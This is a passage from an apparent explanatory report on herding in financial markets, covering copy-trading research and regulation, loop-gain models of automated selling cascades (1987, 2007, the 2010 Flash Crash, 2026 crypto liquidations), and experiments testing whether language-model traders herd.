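The effect of seeing the ranking is better established than the additional effect of the copy button. With 48 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 48 versus 65 percent about one time in ten. In the journal version, Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2020) also report that the ranking increased risk taking and the option to copy increased it further.

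The top earner then switched to a much safer asset for the second round, which the copiers had not expected. The switch worked out well, and the group with the copy button earned the most on average. But 12 people got the same result from a decision that none of them had made or could see in advance.

Some leaders may look safe because their losses are rare. Apesteguia and colleagues cite a study of eToro by Liu and co-authors, which found that copied trades were profitable more often than other trades but lost more when they went wrong. They also cite Pelster and Hofmann, who found that traders with followers were more prone to sell winning positions early and hold on to losing ones. A leader who trades like this will rank well by percentage of profitable trades until there is a large loss, and by then many followers may share it.

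### How much warning do followers get?

Followers could escape a leader's collapse if the leader's behaviour changed beforehand. Peng (2026), in *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups*, tested for such changes on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange with public trading records. Of the 37,895 accounts on its leaderboard, Peng kept the 10,395 that had once held at least $25,000 and followed them for 11 months from June 2025. An account counted as collapsed if it fell more than 70 percent from its peak and did not soon recover. Trading losses also had to account for at least half of the fall, because most of the apparent collapses were only withdrawals.

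Peng compared when losses began with when behaviour changed in 2,477 collapsed accounts. Peng counted losses as beginning when an account first fell 10 percent below its peak. A change in behaviour could be a jump in leverage beyond the account's usual range, adding to a losing position at unusually high leverage, or a sharp drop in the use of stop orders.

Behaviour changed before the losses in only 9 percent of the accounts. Another 69 percent showed no gradual behavioural signal, and in nearly all the rest the change came at the same time as the losses or after them. In the accounts where behaviour changed first, it did so a median of 13 days before the losses, and in all but one the change was a rise in leverage.

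Peng also built a more elaborate detector and fixed its settings before testing it on accounts that had not been used to build it. It raised an early alarm for 2.1 percent of the accounts that later collapsed and 4 percent of the stable ones, so it did no better than guessing. A simple alarm for unusually high leverage did a little better, flagging 10.5 percent of the accounts that collapsed and 7.4 percent of the stable ones.

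Somebody might have wanted to copy these accounts, but Peng did not show that anybody had, and did not measure any follower's losses. The leverage estimate was also rough, so the method may have missed some warnings. Peng works for Mnemox AI, a trading-software firm, but the result counts against a kind of monitoring that such firms might sell.

The choice of days is a more serious limit for studying correlated failure. Peng left out three days on which at least 3 percent of active accounts collapsed, because a shock to the whole market was the likely cause. That makes sense for a study of whether individual collapses are predictable, but it removes the days on which the most accounts failed together.

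Peng recommends a simple limit on losses instead of behavioural monitoring. This is the stop rule from the worked example, and it has the same weaknesses if the price jumps or everyone sells at once. The study did not measure how much money the limit would have saved.

### Rules that protect followers one at a time

In the European Union, the rules depend mainly on whether the client must approve each trade. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing On supervisory expectations in relation to firms offering copy trading* (2023) sets out how the EU's securities markets authority and national regulators interpret the law. A firm that copies trades automatically is managing the client's portfolio, so it needs authorisation to do this and must check that the trades suit the client. This applies even if clients have a few minutes to cancel a trade or can set a stop. If the client must approve every trade, the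 firm may instead be giving advice or passing on orders, which carry different duties.

A leader decides what to trade without knowing the followers' finances or tolerance for risk. ESMA therefore expects firms that manage portfolios through copy trading to select leaders, evaluate their trading and set limits on it. Supervisors can ask how a firm stops the automatic copying of an unsuitable trade, and whether a leader's pay depends on the number of followers or the value of copied trades. ESMA's briefing is not binding, but the laws it is based on are. For crypto-assets, which come under a separate EU law, ESMA refers firms to the same guidance.

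National rules on copy trading vary, according to IOSCO's May 2025 survey. Japan requires leaders to register if they have a contract to give investment advice for pay, and its regulator thinks this is probably why copy trading is rare there. Israel has specific rules for social trading platforms, which must monitor conversations between leaders and followers so that leaders don't present their trades as personal advice. Australia requires firms to define which customers a product is meant for, and in 2023 its regulator sued a platform under this rule in a case that involved copy trading. In the United Kingdom, firms may have to assess whether the service suits each customer.

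IOSCO also recommends five good practices to firms, including procedures for choosing and removing leaders and regular reviews of how followers fare. None of the five limits the number of accounts that may follow one leader or the size of their combined position. In the worked example, all 500 followers could pass a suitability check and still try to sell at the same moment.

Some platforms calculate a risk rating for each leader and disable copying when the rating gets too high. This could stop people from joining a leader with tenfold leverage. But if the cut-off also closes existing positions, it causes the joint exit it should prevent. A platform could reduce that danger by blocking new copied trades first and letting followers close their existing positions gradually, though they would risk further losses until they did.

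### Has copy trading moved a market?

None of this research shows that copy trading has moved a whole market. Joseph and colleagues measured traders' results, not their effect on prices. In the experiment by Apesteguia and colleagues, a computer generated the prices and participants could not affect them. IOSCO lists price impact as a risk but does not estimate its size. A 2012 study of eToro by Pan, Altshuler and Pentland comes closest to showing a wider effect. Apesteguia and colleagues summarise it as linking the platform's users to more volatile strategies and market overreaction, but that link does not measure how far copied orders moved a price.

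The case for synchronised losses is much stronger, partly because such losses follow from how the accounts work. If a platform copies a leader's trades in proportion, followers who stay connected must lose when the leader does.

A large effect on a major market would also be surprising at the volumes reported so far. eToro's chief executive put the platform's trading at more than $300 billion in all of 2016, which is less than the world's currency markets handle in a day. Many retail customers trade contracts with their broker instead of buying the asset itself, and those orders affect the market price only if the broker hedges them. Followers are more likely to move the price of a small company's shares or a little-traded crypto-asset, where a few million dollars of orders can be a large part of a day's trading. Platforms could test this with records they already have, by comparing the price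 each follower paid with the price the leader paid and checking whether the gap grows with the number of followers.

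## How automated selling triggers more selling

The 500 followers in the copy-trading example sold together because they shared a leader and a stop rule. Accounts with no such link can still trigger one another's sales because they trade at the same prices, even if their owners don't know the other accounts exist. One account sells and the price falls. The fall triggers a second account's automatic risk rule, which cuts a position when losses or volatility pass a set level. The second account's sale lowers the price further, which may trigger a third account's rule.

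### The loop gain

How much further the price falls depends on how much selling the rules trigger and on the price impact of those sales, which is the price change they cause. Suppose every 1 percent fall in a stock index triggers $2 billion of automatic sales, and every $1 billion of sales lowers the index by 0.25 percent. A 1 percent fall then causes a further fall of 0.5 percent. The ratio of the second fall to the first, here 0.5, is the loop gain, κ. If bad news lowers the index by 2 percent, the first round of automatic selling lowers it by another 1 percent, the next round by 0.5 percent, and so on.

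For a first move of Δp, the total move S is

S = Δp + κΔp + κ²Δp + κ³Δp + …

Multiplying S by κ gives the same series without its first term, so κS = S − Δp. Solving for S gives

S = Δp / (1 − κ)

In the example, 2 percent of bad news becomes a fall of 4 percent.

| Loop gain κ | Total move, as a multiple of the first | Rounds of selling until 90% of the total has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1 |
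| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 44 |

Kohli derives this formula for AI wealth advisers whose risk rules sell into a falling market. Simulated rounds of selling reproduced the multiples almost exactly.

A small increase in κ has a much larger effect when κ is already high. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 makes the total move 14 percent larger, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it. At 1 or above, the formula no longer applies because each round is at least as large as the one before. The fall then continues until the sellers run out of things to sell, buyers step in or somebody stops the trading. The two booksellers' programs on Amazon also responded to each other at a rate of 1 or above, and they continued until somebody noticed.

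The equation κS = S − Δp also means that κ is the share of the total fall that the automated reactions cause. Anyone who blames automated selling for most of a crash is therefore claiming that κ was above 0.5.

In Kohli's formula, κ is proportional to the automated accounts' share of the market. If κ is 0.5 when they hold 5 percent, it reaches 1 when they hold 10 percent, provided nothing else changes. The owner of a single account can't work out κ from their own risk rule, and a rule that is sensible for one investor may be dangerous once enough others adopt similar ones.

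### Why most cascades stop

The formula assumes that selling twice as much moves the price twice as far. In many markets, the price move grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the amount sold, so doubling the move takes four times the sales.

If a 1 percent fall triggers sales that lower the price by another 1 percent, and impact is proportional to sales, κ is 1 and the fall never ends. If impact instead follows the square root of total sales, the cumulative fall goes from 1 percent to 2, then 2.41, then 2.55, and levels off at 2.62. It levels off because each additional sale lowers the price by less, while sales grow only in proportion to the fall. A first fall of 4 percent would end at about 6.6 percent, so it would grow about 1.6 times, compared with 2.6 times for the 1 percent fall.

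Smaller shocks grow by a larger multiple. With the same numbers, a first fall of 0.1 percent would end at about 1.2 percent, twelve times as large. Real risk rules usually ignore moves that small, but the example shows that square-root impact limits how far a cascade runs without preventing one from starting.

This brake can also weaken when it matters most. In Kohli's model, impact rises with volatility, so the same sale moves the price further in a turbulent market, though the simulated advisers still never set off an unlimited fall within realistic ranges. The square-root rule also describes markets that still have buyers.

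### October 1987: selling by formula

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent, its largest one-day fall. The Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) traced much of the selling to portfolio insurance, a strategy used by pension funds and other large investors. A computer model set the proportion of the portfolio to hold in stocks at each level of the market, lowering it as the market fell. Under a typical model, an investor would sell more than 20 percent of the portfolio after a 10 percent fall in the market.

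Most insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a stock index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate stocks. Their selling pushed futures below the value of the stocks themselves. Traders called index arbitrageurs then bought the cheap futures and sold the stocks, which pushed stock prices down too. Under the insurers' models, lower stock prices required more selling.

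Stocks began to fall on Wednesday 14 October after two pieces of news. The US trade deficit came out about $1.5 billion higher than markets expected, which drove up interest rates, and members of a congressional committee filed a bill to remove tax benefits for corporate takeovers. As stocks fell, portfolio insurers sold futures worth $530 million that day, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday. Investors had $60 to $90 billion under portfolio insurance, and after a 10 percent fall the models called for at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. One client learned over the weekend that its model called for selling 70 percent of its remaining stocks on Monday.

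Falling behind lowered the loop gain at first, because the insurers were making less than a third of the sales their formulas called for. But it also left a backlog that other traders could predict. According to the task force, some aggressive institutions sold early, expecting to buy back at lower prices once the insurers had caught up.

The task force's own figures for large institutions on Monday give more support to the first part of this story than to the second. Subtracting each group's purchases from its sales gives the following, in billions of dollars, with a minus sign for net purchases:

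| Group | Stocks | Index futures | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurers | 1.30 | 3.92 | 5.22 |
| Mutual funds | 0.22 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| Other pension funds | −0.61 | 0.18 | −0.42 |
| Trading-oriented investors | 0.44 | −1.92 | −1.49 |

The trading-oriented investors, who were suspected of selling ahead of the insurers, bought more than they sold. But daily totals can hide well-timed morning trades, and the sample excludes smaller institutions and some brokers. Mutual funds also did more harm than their total suggests, since a single fund group made about a quarter of all stock sales in the first half hour. Still, only the insurers were heavy net sellers over the day.

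Tuesday's suspension of futures trading was close to an experiment. By 12:15 p.m., index futures had fallen 27 percent in just over two hours, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in them. This cut most portfolio insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed just after 1 p.m., the insurers started selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. But the suspension also removed a cheaper alternative to buying stocks and took an alarming futures price off traders' screens, so the rise can't be attributed to the insurers' absence alone.

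The US futures regulator was unconvinced that a cascade explained the crash. In its final report, the CFTC (1988) argued that the theory described at most a brief, limited realignment of futures and stock prices that resulted from a change in the market's underlying level and did not cause it. Trading in London gives this view some support. Shares there were down 10 percent by midday on Monday, before New York had opened, though a storm had closed the London market on Friday, so it had an earlier American fall to catch up with.

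The rebound allows a crude estimate, which is consistent with both views. The Dow fell from about 2,246 on Friday to 1,738 on Monday night, then settled between 1,900 and 2,000 over the following days, regaining 32 to 52 percent of Monday's fall. If automated reactions caused all of the temporary part and none of the lasting part, κ was between about 0.3 and 0.5, and the reactions made the fall 1.5 to 2 times as large as it would have been without them. Both assumptions are doubtful. Some of Monday's temporary selling came from people, and announced share buybacks of more than $6 billion and the Federal Reserve's promise to supply money both helped the recovery.

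The portfolio insurers did little direct copying during the cascade. They did not need to see one another's orders, because they all watched the same index. The cascade was driven by their reactions to prices, and it was large because many investors used similar formulas and so made the same trades at once. They also held much the same assets, the broad American stock market. Before the cascade, though, some pension funds may have adopted portfolio insurance because others had. The money under it more than quadrupled during 1987.

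### August 2007: the same positions in different funds

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that picked stocks by computer suffered losses unprecedented in their history. These funds were market-neutral, meaning they bought stocks their models ranked as attractive and bet against an equal value of stocks the models ranked as poor. Gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market should have cancelled out.

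Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suggested that one or more large portfolios of this kind had been sold off quickly, probably because a multi-strategy fund or a bank's trading desk needed cash or wanted to reduce its risk. The seller's losses may have come from elsewhere, but to close its positions it had to sell its favoured stocks and buy back the ones it had bet against, and other funds had made the same bets.

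Suppose another fund has $100 million of its own money, $400 million in favoured stocks and $400 million in bets against others. The first fund's trades push the favoured stocks down by 2 percent and the others up by 2 percent. The second fund loses $8 million on each side, or 16 percent of its money, though the market as a whole has barely moved. With $84 million left, it must shrink each side to $336 million to get back to its usual leverage. It sells $56 million of the favoured stocks and buys back $72 million of the others, which pushes the favoured stocks down further and the others up further, adding to its own losses and those of every other fund with the same holdings.

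Khandani and Lo concluded that the first losses spread in this way, setting off stop rules and cuts in leverage at other funds on 9 August. The strategies rebounded strongly on 10 August, as would be expected after forced selling, because prices had moved without any bad news about the companies.

In a follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) looked for when the unwinding began. They simulated portfolios built on five common ways of ranking stocks and found signs of unwinding from July, well before the worst week. There was a burst on 1 August between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. and a longer one from the opening on 6 August until 1 p.m. They also simulated a simple market-making strategy, which earns money by buying from hurried sellers and selling to hurried buyers. It made money before and after the worst week but lost heavily during it. They take this as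 evidence that the firms that normally absorb such trades pulled back starting on 8 August. With fewer of them in the market, each sale would have moved prices further and raised the loop gain.

Khandani and Lo inferred all of this from prices and simulated strategies, not from the funds' own books, and they call their conclusions conjectures. They did not identify the first seller. But their explanation does account for why the losses hit a particular kind of fund so hard, which would otherwise be odd.

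Shared positions were the main cause here, and mattered more than in 1987. A fund with the same stop rule but different holdings could have escaped the losses. Losses spread from fund to fund as the funds reacted to prices. The account does not require any fund to have copied another's trades that week, although the funds probably held the same stocks partly because their managers had read the same research and hired from the same places.

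### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 began with a single large order. The standard account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote jointly and released that September. Most of the relevant trading was in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 stock index, worth a little over $50,000 at the time.

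Traders had been nervous all day about the Greek debt crisis, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its stock holdings. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and seldom hold a position for long. Arbitrageurs also bought E-minis and sold the equivalent stocks, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market, as in 1987. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their positions.

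By then the fast traders were mostly trading with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The staff report compares this to a game of hot potato.

Those trades mattered because the selling program set its pace by trading volume. A contract that changed hands several times counted several times, so repeated trading of the same contracts let the program sell faster. This is a second loop, through volume instead of price. If each contract the program sold led to ten trades in all within a minute, those trades alone would allow it to sell 0.9 contracts in the next minute. At a little over 11 trades per contract, the program's selling would sustain itself without any other activity. This only illustrates how the rule could go wrong, because much of the actual volume had other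 sources.

By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-mini had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. Waiting buy orders had dropped to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of that morning's level. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds because the next batch of sales would have moved the price by more than six index points, the limit for this contract. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction that matched the waiting orders at a single price.

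Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and the price steadied. Over the next 23 minutes the E-mini gained 6.4 percent, which more than made up for the fall. The selling program was still running for the first few of those minutes, and it sold most of its remaining 40,000 contracts as the price rose.

The worst prices came after the pause, in individual stocks and exchange-traded funds. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, and the decline triggered these when hardly anyone was buying. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60 percent above or below the 2:40 price. By about 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

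### What caused the Flash Crash?

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. They picked out accounts that regularly bought and sold without building up large positions, and divided them into high-frequency traders and slower market makers. Together, these accounts never held more than a net 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the mutual fund company wanted to sell. Other buyers had to take the rest, and the price had to fall far enough to attract them.

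Kirilenko and colleagues then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with prices. The market makers' pattern changed during the crash, but the high-frequency traders' pattern did not, which counts against the idea that fast traders panicked or suddenly changed strategy. They normally bought just before prices rose and sold just before they fell, often by taking the last few contracts on offer at a given price. On a calm day such trades go in both directions and roughly cancel out, but when nearly all the pressure is downwards, they speed up the fall. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it.

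Some dispute that the mutual fund company's order was the trigger. The data firm Nanex argued that the program never placed orders designed to trade immediately, only offers that waited for a buyer. If so, it could hardly have chased the price down. According to a later study of the program's trades by Menkveld and Yueshen, which Kirilenko and colleagues cite, about half of its orders were designed to trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen also suspect that the usual arbitrage between E-minis and the matching stock fund broke down, leaving the futures market to absorb the selling alone. Another group found abnormal trading patterns hours before the program started. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel, and said that this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year.

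The CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, pointed to bad news from Europe and said that its markets had worked properly throughout. It had an obvious interest in saying so, though its five-second pause did work as designed. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

That seems right, because the order alone can't explain the timing. The program sold about as many contracts during the recovery as during the fall, so the difference was in how willing others were to buy. Plausibly, on a bad day, the order used up the capacity of firms that hold positions only briefly, and the price then fell until slower investors noticed. The pause may have given them time to notice. It came at the very bottom, which suggests it helped, but there is only one such case, and we can't know what would have happened without the pause.

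The crash was mostly a reaction to traces of earlier trades. The selling program responded to volume, the arbitrageurs to gaps between prices, and the stop-loss orders to the resulting falls. Shared positions contributed less to this crash than to the other three episodes, because the fast traders held too little. There was also little copying, unless one counts firms that all react to the same order book in the same way, which is better described as common design.

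### December 2026: forced selling in crypto

Crypto exchanges, rather than traders, often set the risk rule. Someone who borrows to buy Bitcoin must keep a minimum amount of collateral. If the price falls too far, the exchange sells the position without asking, which is called a liquidation.

On 3 December 2026, Bitcoin fell about 14 percent in 24 hours to around $51,300. EconoTimes' *Leveraged Crypto Liquidations Reach $2.64 Billion in 24 Hours* (2026) reported that exchanges had closed the positions of 309,494 traders, an average of about $8,500 each. The largest position closed was a $42 million bet on Bitcoin at Hyperliquid, the exchange whose public records Peng used to study collapsing accounts. Bets on rising prices made up between 83 and 85 percent of the $2.64 billion. The rest were bets on falling prices, which exchanges close by buying instead of selling. These bets can fail even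 when the market drops, because some coins still rise. Zcash gained almost 14 percent.

Leverage determines which traders are forced to sell first. A trader with 50 times leverage loses their whole stake after a 2 percent fall, and one with 20 times leverage after a 5 percent fall. Exchanges close the positions slightly earlier to protect themselves. These forced sales can push the price down to the level where the next positions are closed.

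So κ varies with the price. Suppose every $100 million of forced sales lowers the price by 0.2 percent. Where a further 1 percent fall would liquidate $300 million of positions, κ is 0.6, and a decline would tend to stop on its own. Where many traders have their limits close together and the same fall would liquidate $600 million, κ is 1.2, and the price will keep falling until it reaches a level with fewer positions to close. A market that has looked stable for weeks can have such a cluster a few percent below the current price.

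It is unclear whether that happened on 3 December. The total amount the exchanges closed doesn't measure how far the closures moved the price, and a 14 percent fall for any reason would have wiped out everyone with more than about seven times leverage. Separating cause from effect would require matching the times of the forced sales to the price, trade by trade, and comparing their size with ordinary trading. EconoTimes says only that liquidations can add selling pressure in a falling market.

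Shared positions clearly mattered, because most of the traders who were liquidated had made the same bet with borrowed money. When the price fell, the exchanges' rules triggered sales automatically. Some of the traders may have been copying a popular account or one another's posts, but the liquidation figures would be the same whether 309,494 people reached the same view separately or took it from a few leaders.

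## Whether trading algorithms and language-model traders herd

Herding is hard to detect because market records, such as the crypto liquidation figures, contain trades but not the reasons for them. To work around this, some researchers have used unusually detailed records to measure whether algorithms trade alike and what happens to prices when they do. Others have built small artificial markets in which they know what each trader would do with any private signal, so they can tell when a trader would act the same way whatever its signal.

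### Do conventional algorithms trade alike?

Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied EBS, an electronic market where banks trade currencies with one another. Their data cover trading between the euro, the dollar and the yen from 2003, around when computers began trading there, to the end of 2007. The minute-by-minute records separate human trades from computer trades and show which side posted the price and which accepted it.

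The records do not show anyone's strategy, so Chaboud and colleagues inferred how similar the strategies were from who traded with whom. If all the computers are trying to buy euros at the same moment, they can't buy them from one another. Suppose computers post 40 percent of the prices that lead to trades and accept 40 percent of those prices. If traders were matched at random, 16 percent of trades would have a computer on both sides. A much lower share would suggest that the computers were usually trying to trade in the same direction. On EBS, computers traded with one another less than they would have under random matching, which Chaboud and colleagues take as a sign that the computers' strategies were highly correlated.

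They then tested whether computer trading made prices worse, starting with mismatches between the three exchange rates. If a euro costs 1.25 dollars and a dollar costs 120 yen, a euro should cost 150 yen. If it costs 150.15 yen instead, a trader can exchange the three currencies in turn and make 0.1 percent without risk. Computer trading reduced the number of these opportunities, mostly because computers quickly accepted prices that others had left out of line. There were also fewer opportunities when the computers' strategies were more similar, as one would expect if many programs trade on the same error and so correct it.

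The other test looked for short-run patterns in price changes, which suggest that prices have temporarily moved away from their proper level. Computer trading reduced these patterns too, but here mainly because computers posted up-to-date prices. Similarity among the computers made no statistically significant difference.

These algorithms traded alike without doing visible harm, "at least not on average", in the words of the published abstract. That qualification matters because the average could look good despite a rare correlated failure, for example if similar algorithms improved prices on 999 days and deepened a crash on the thousandth.

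In *Interactions among High-Frequency Traders*, Benos, Brugler and colleagues (2017) tracked individual firms' trading in 92 of Britain's largest companies over four months in late 2012. They compared ten high-frequency trading firms with the ten largest investment banks. When one high-frequency firm bought aggressively, accepting a seller's price instead of posting its own and waiting, other high-frequency firms tended to buy aggressively soon afterwards. The banks showed little of this pattern. When one bank added to its holdings of a share, other banks tended to reduce theirs, so the banks absorbed one another's trades.

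A sequence like this could mean that the later firms copied the first, or that all of them reacted to the same news at slightly different speeds. Benos and colleagues tested this by looking at how prices moved afterwards. A price change should last if the firms were responding to real information, and reverse if their trading had merely pushed the price. Price changes tended to last after high-frequency firms traded in the same direction, but tended to reverse after the banks did. Benos and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency firms were acting on similar information, which would make their agreement a case of common inputs.

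The test is better at showing that the trades were informed than at ruling out copying. If one firm had traded on good information and nine had copied it, the price change would also have lasted. The comparison with banks is imperfect too, because some banks have their own high-frequency desks and the data do not separate these from the rest of the bank.

Neither study reports how similar the algorithms were at the worst moments. Benos and colleagues cite one relevant study, in which Anand and Venkataraman found that market makers on the Toronto Stock Exchange acted more alike when prices were calm. This is mildly reassuring, because market makers withdrawing at the same time does the most damage in turbulent markets.

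### A market where signals are visible

In a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset in groups of eight. The experiment used Avery and Zemsky's market model, with a white or blue signal that was right 70 percent of the time. Before seeing a signal, every participant stated what they would do for each color. A computer then picked one person, drew that person's signal and carried out the matching decision. The others saw the trade but not the signal, the price changed, and the next turn began.

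Asking for a decision on each colour reveals an information cascade directly, because someone who would buy on both white and blue is ignoring the signal.

The professionals traded in both versions of that market. Herding was never profitable in the first, because the price responded fully to each trade, but it was sometimes profitable in the second, because the price moved only a little.

Hansen and Lee reran both versions with language models in place of people. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. They ran separate markets for each model and averaged the results. Each agent received the rules, the current price, past trades and a record of its own earlier decisions and reasons.

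| Decision | People, responsive price | Models, responsive price | People, slow price | Models, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the signal, whichever it is | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follows one signal, doesn't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Makes the same trade on either signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Doesn't trade on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
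| Trades against both signals | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee summarise the third row as showing cascades in 0 to 9 percent of the models' decisions and around 20 percent of people's. The human figure is right only for the responsive price; with the slow price it was 12 percent. But people who refuse to trade whichever signal they receive are also ignoring it, and counting them raises the human rate to 31 percent with the responsive price and 29 percent with the slow one.

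The averages combine models that behaved very differently. With the responsive price, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98 percent of decisions and Claude 3.7 in 71 percent. Nova Pro and Claude 3.5 followed theirs in only 38 and 37 percent, less often than the professionals did. Those two models often followed one signal and did not trade on the other.

### Why the models went against the crowd

Every cascade trade that the models made went against the majority of earlier trades. Judging by their explanations, this was because many of them estimated the asset's value from their own signal alone and ignored earlier trades. A good signal gave 0.7 × 100 = 70 and a bad one gave 30. An agent that reasoned this way would sell on either signal once the price rose above 70, and buy on either once it fell below 30.

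In one market the price had fallen to 15.52, and an agent reasoned that the asset was cheap because it was worth 30 even with a bad signal. But the low price reflected what earlier sellers knew. Combining that price with a bad signal gives a value of about 7, so the agent should have sold.

Ignoring the other traders was also costly when the price was slow to respond. In one case, Claude 3.7 saw four purchases and one sale, with the price at 61.77. It valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, so it planned to buy on the first and sell on the second. The correct values were 96 and 83, so buying was better either way. The models could have profited by herding in 37 percent of their decisions in this version, but they never did so.

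The models followed their own signals in more than 99 percent of decisions even in a third version, which fixed the price at 50 so that herding was often profitable.

The stated reasons are imperfect evidence because a model's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer. With the slow price, both Claude models calculated the value from the signal alone in 99 percent of their explanations, but Llama 3 did so in only 4 percent. Llama 3 mentioned past trades or the market trend in 31 percent of its explanations but still followed its signal every time.

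These results seem to conflict with the first section's examples, in which models gave too much weight to repeated reports. The format probably accounts for much of the difference. Here the instructions state the signal's accuracy as a number, so a model can get an answer with one multiplication. The other agents' trades come as a bare list, and the model has to work out what they imply. An agent that reads other agents' written opinions, or has no numerical signal of its own, is in a very different position, so the results don't show that models generally resist copying.

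### What happened when the models were told to follow

Hansen and Lee wanted to know how a model would behave if a financial firm had tuned it for profit. To approximate this tuning, whenever they calculated that herding was the better choice, they added a note to the prompt that "it is optimal to follow the herd and buy regardless of the signal", or the equivalent for selling.

With the slow price, the models herded in 47 percent of decisions, compared with none before. They now had the opportunity to herd in 82 percent of decisions, so they still turned down many of these opportunities. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded in 75 percent of their decisions, Claude 3.7 in 40 percent, and Nova Pro never.

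This had a much stronger effect than an instruction to maximise profit, which Hansen and Lee tested separately. They told models to act as a professional trader who maximises the firm's profits, or as a robo-adviser that uses all available information to maximise its payoff, and these agents behaved much like the originals. Changing the value of the experimental currency from nothing to a million pounds per unit also had little effect. So the models could follow the crowd when somebody else had worked out that they should, but a general instruction to make money did not lead them to work it out themselves.

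The advice also double-counts signals, a problem that Eyster and Rabin described. In Hansen and Lee's formula, every purchase multiplies a trader's odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.26, even when the buyer was only following the herd. Suppose the first two traders buy because of good signals and the next three copy them. Under the experiment's pricing rule, the price is then 69.0. A trader with a bad signal that disregards the three copied purchases values the asset at 68.6, so it should sell, and its trade would reveal new information. The formula instead counts five good signals, which gives a value of about 96 and a recommendation to buy.

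The guided models' average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experimental currency per decision, but that figure depends on the same formula, so it probably overstates the benefit of herding. A firm that tuned a trading model on similar advice would train it to treat copied decisions as evidence.

### What changed in 2026

Hansen and Lee's revised draft from March 2026 and Lee's conference slides from June still cover the same four models, all several generations old by the end of 2026, and the models' results are unchanged. The revision changes how the human results look and adds simulations of how the behaviour could affect prices.

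The original paper gave no estimate of how much of the human cascade trading was herding, because Cipriani and Guarino's published figures don't show how often purchases and sales differed by enough to tell. Hansen and Lee have now estimated this by simulating the missing trade histories 10,000 times. With the responsive price, cascade trades went with the crowd in about 5 percent of all decisions and against it in about 9 percent. The remaining cascade trades, about 5 percent of decisions, came when purchases and sales were level and there was no crowd to follow. With the slow price, people herded in about 6 percent of decisions.

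The gap between people and models is therefore smaller for herding than for cascades. The models herded in 0 percent of decisions and the professionals in roughly 5 or 6 percent. With the slow price, herding would have been profitable in about 40 percent of the professionals' decisions, but they took those chances in only 4 percent.

The new price simulations ran for 100 trades, with traders who behaved as the people or the models did in the experiment. With the responsive price, prices approached the asset's true value faster in markets of models than in markets of people. Markets with an equal mixture of the two also did well.

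The guided models' results were more worrying in the slow-price market. Their median pricing error fell to zero faster than that of the people or the unguided models, but their average error did not. After 100 trades, the price was within 0.13 of the true value in three quarters of the runs, but in the worst run it was off by 99.99, almost the whole possible range. In a few runs, a herd formed on wrong signals and never recovered. A firm that tested such traders on only a few runs would probably see just the improvement.

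The double counting may partly explain those runs. In the example above, a trader who discounted the copied purchases would have broken the herd at the sixth trade. Traders who keep counting them have no reason to break it, because each further purchase raises their odds by more than it raises the market maker's.

Other experiments disagree about whether language models produce bubbles. Hansen and Lee cite Henning and co-authors, whose model traders kept prices close to the asset's underlying value, and Muntoni, who found something similar but only under some prompts and settings. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) report bubbles. Their language-model agents traded in a simulated auction and forecast that recent price movements would continue, giving the most weight to the latest ones. Their combined trading reproduced patterns from a 1988 experiment by Smith and co-authors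 in which people created bubbles. Changing the prompts to strengthen or weaken particular habits of reasoning significantly changed the size of the bubbles.

These agents reacted to prices, whereas Hansen and Lee tested whether agents would abandon a signal of known accuracy. Both results can be right, because a model may stick to a clear private signal when it has one and follow price movements when it has to forecast the market.

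### What the laboratory leaves out

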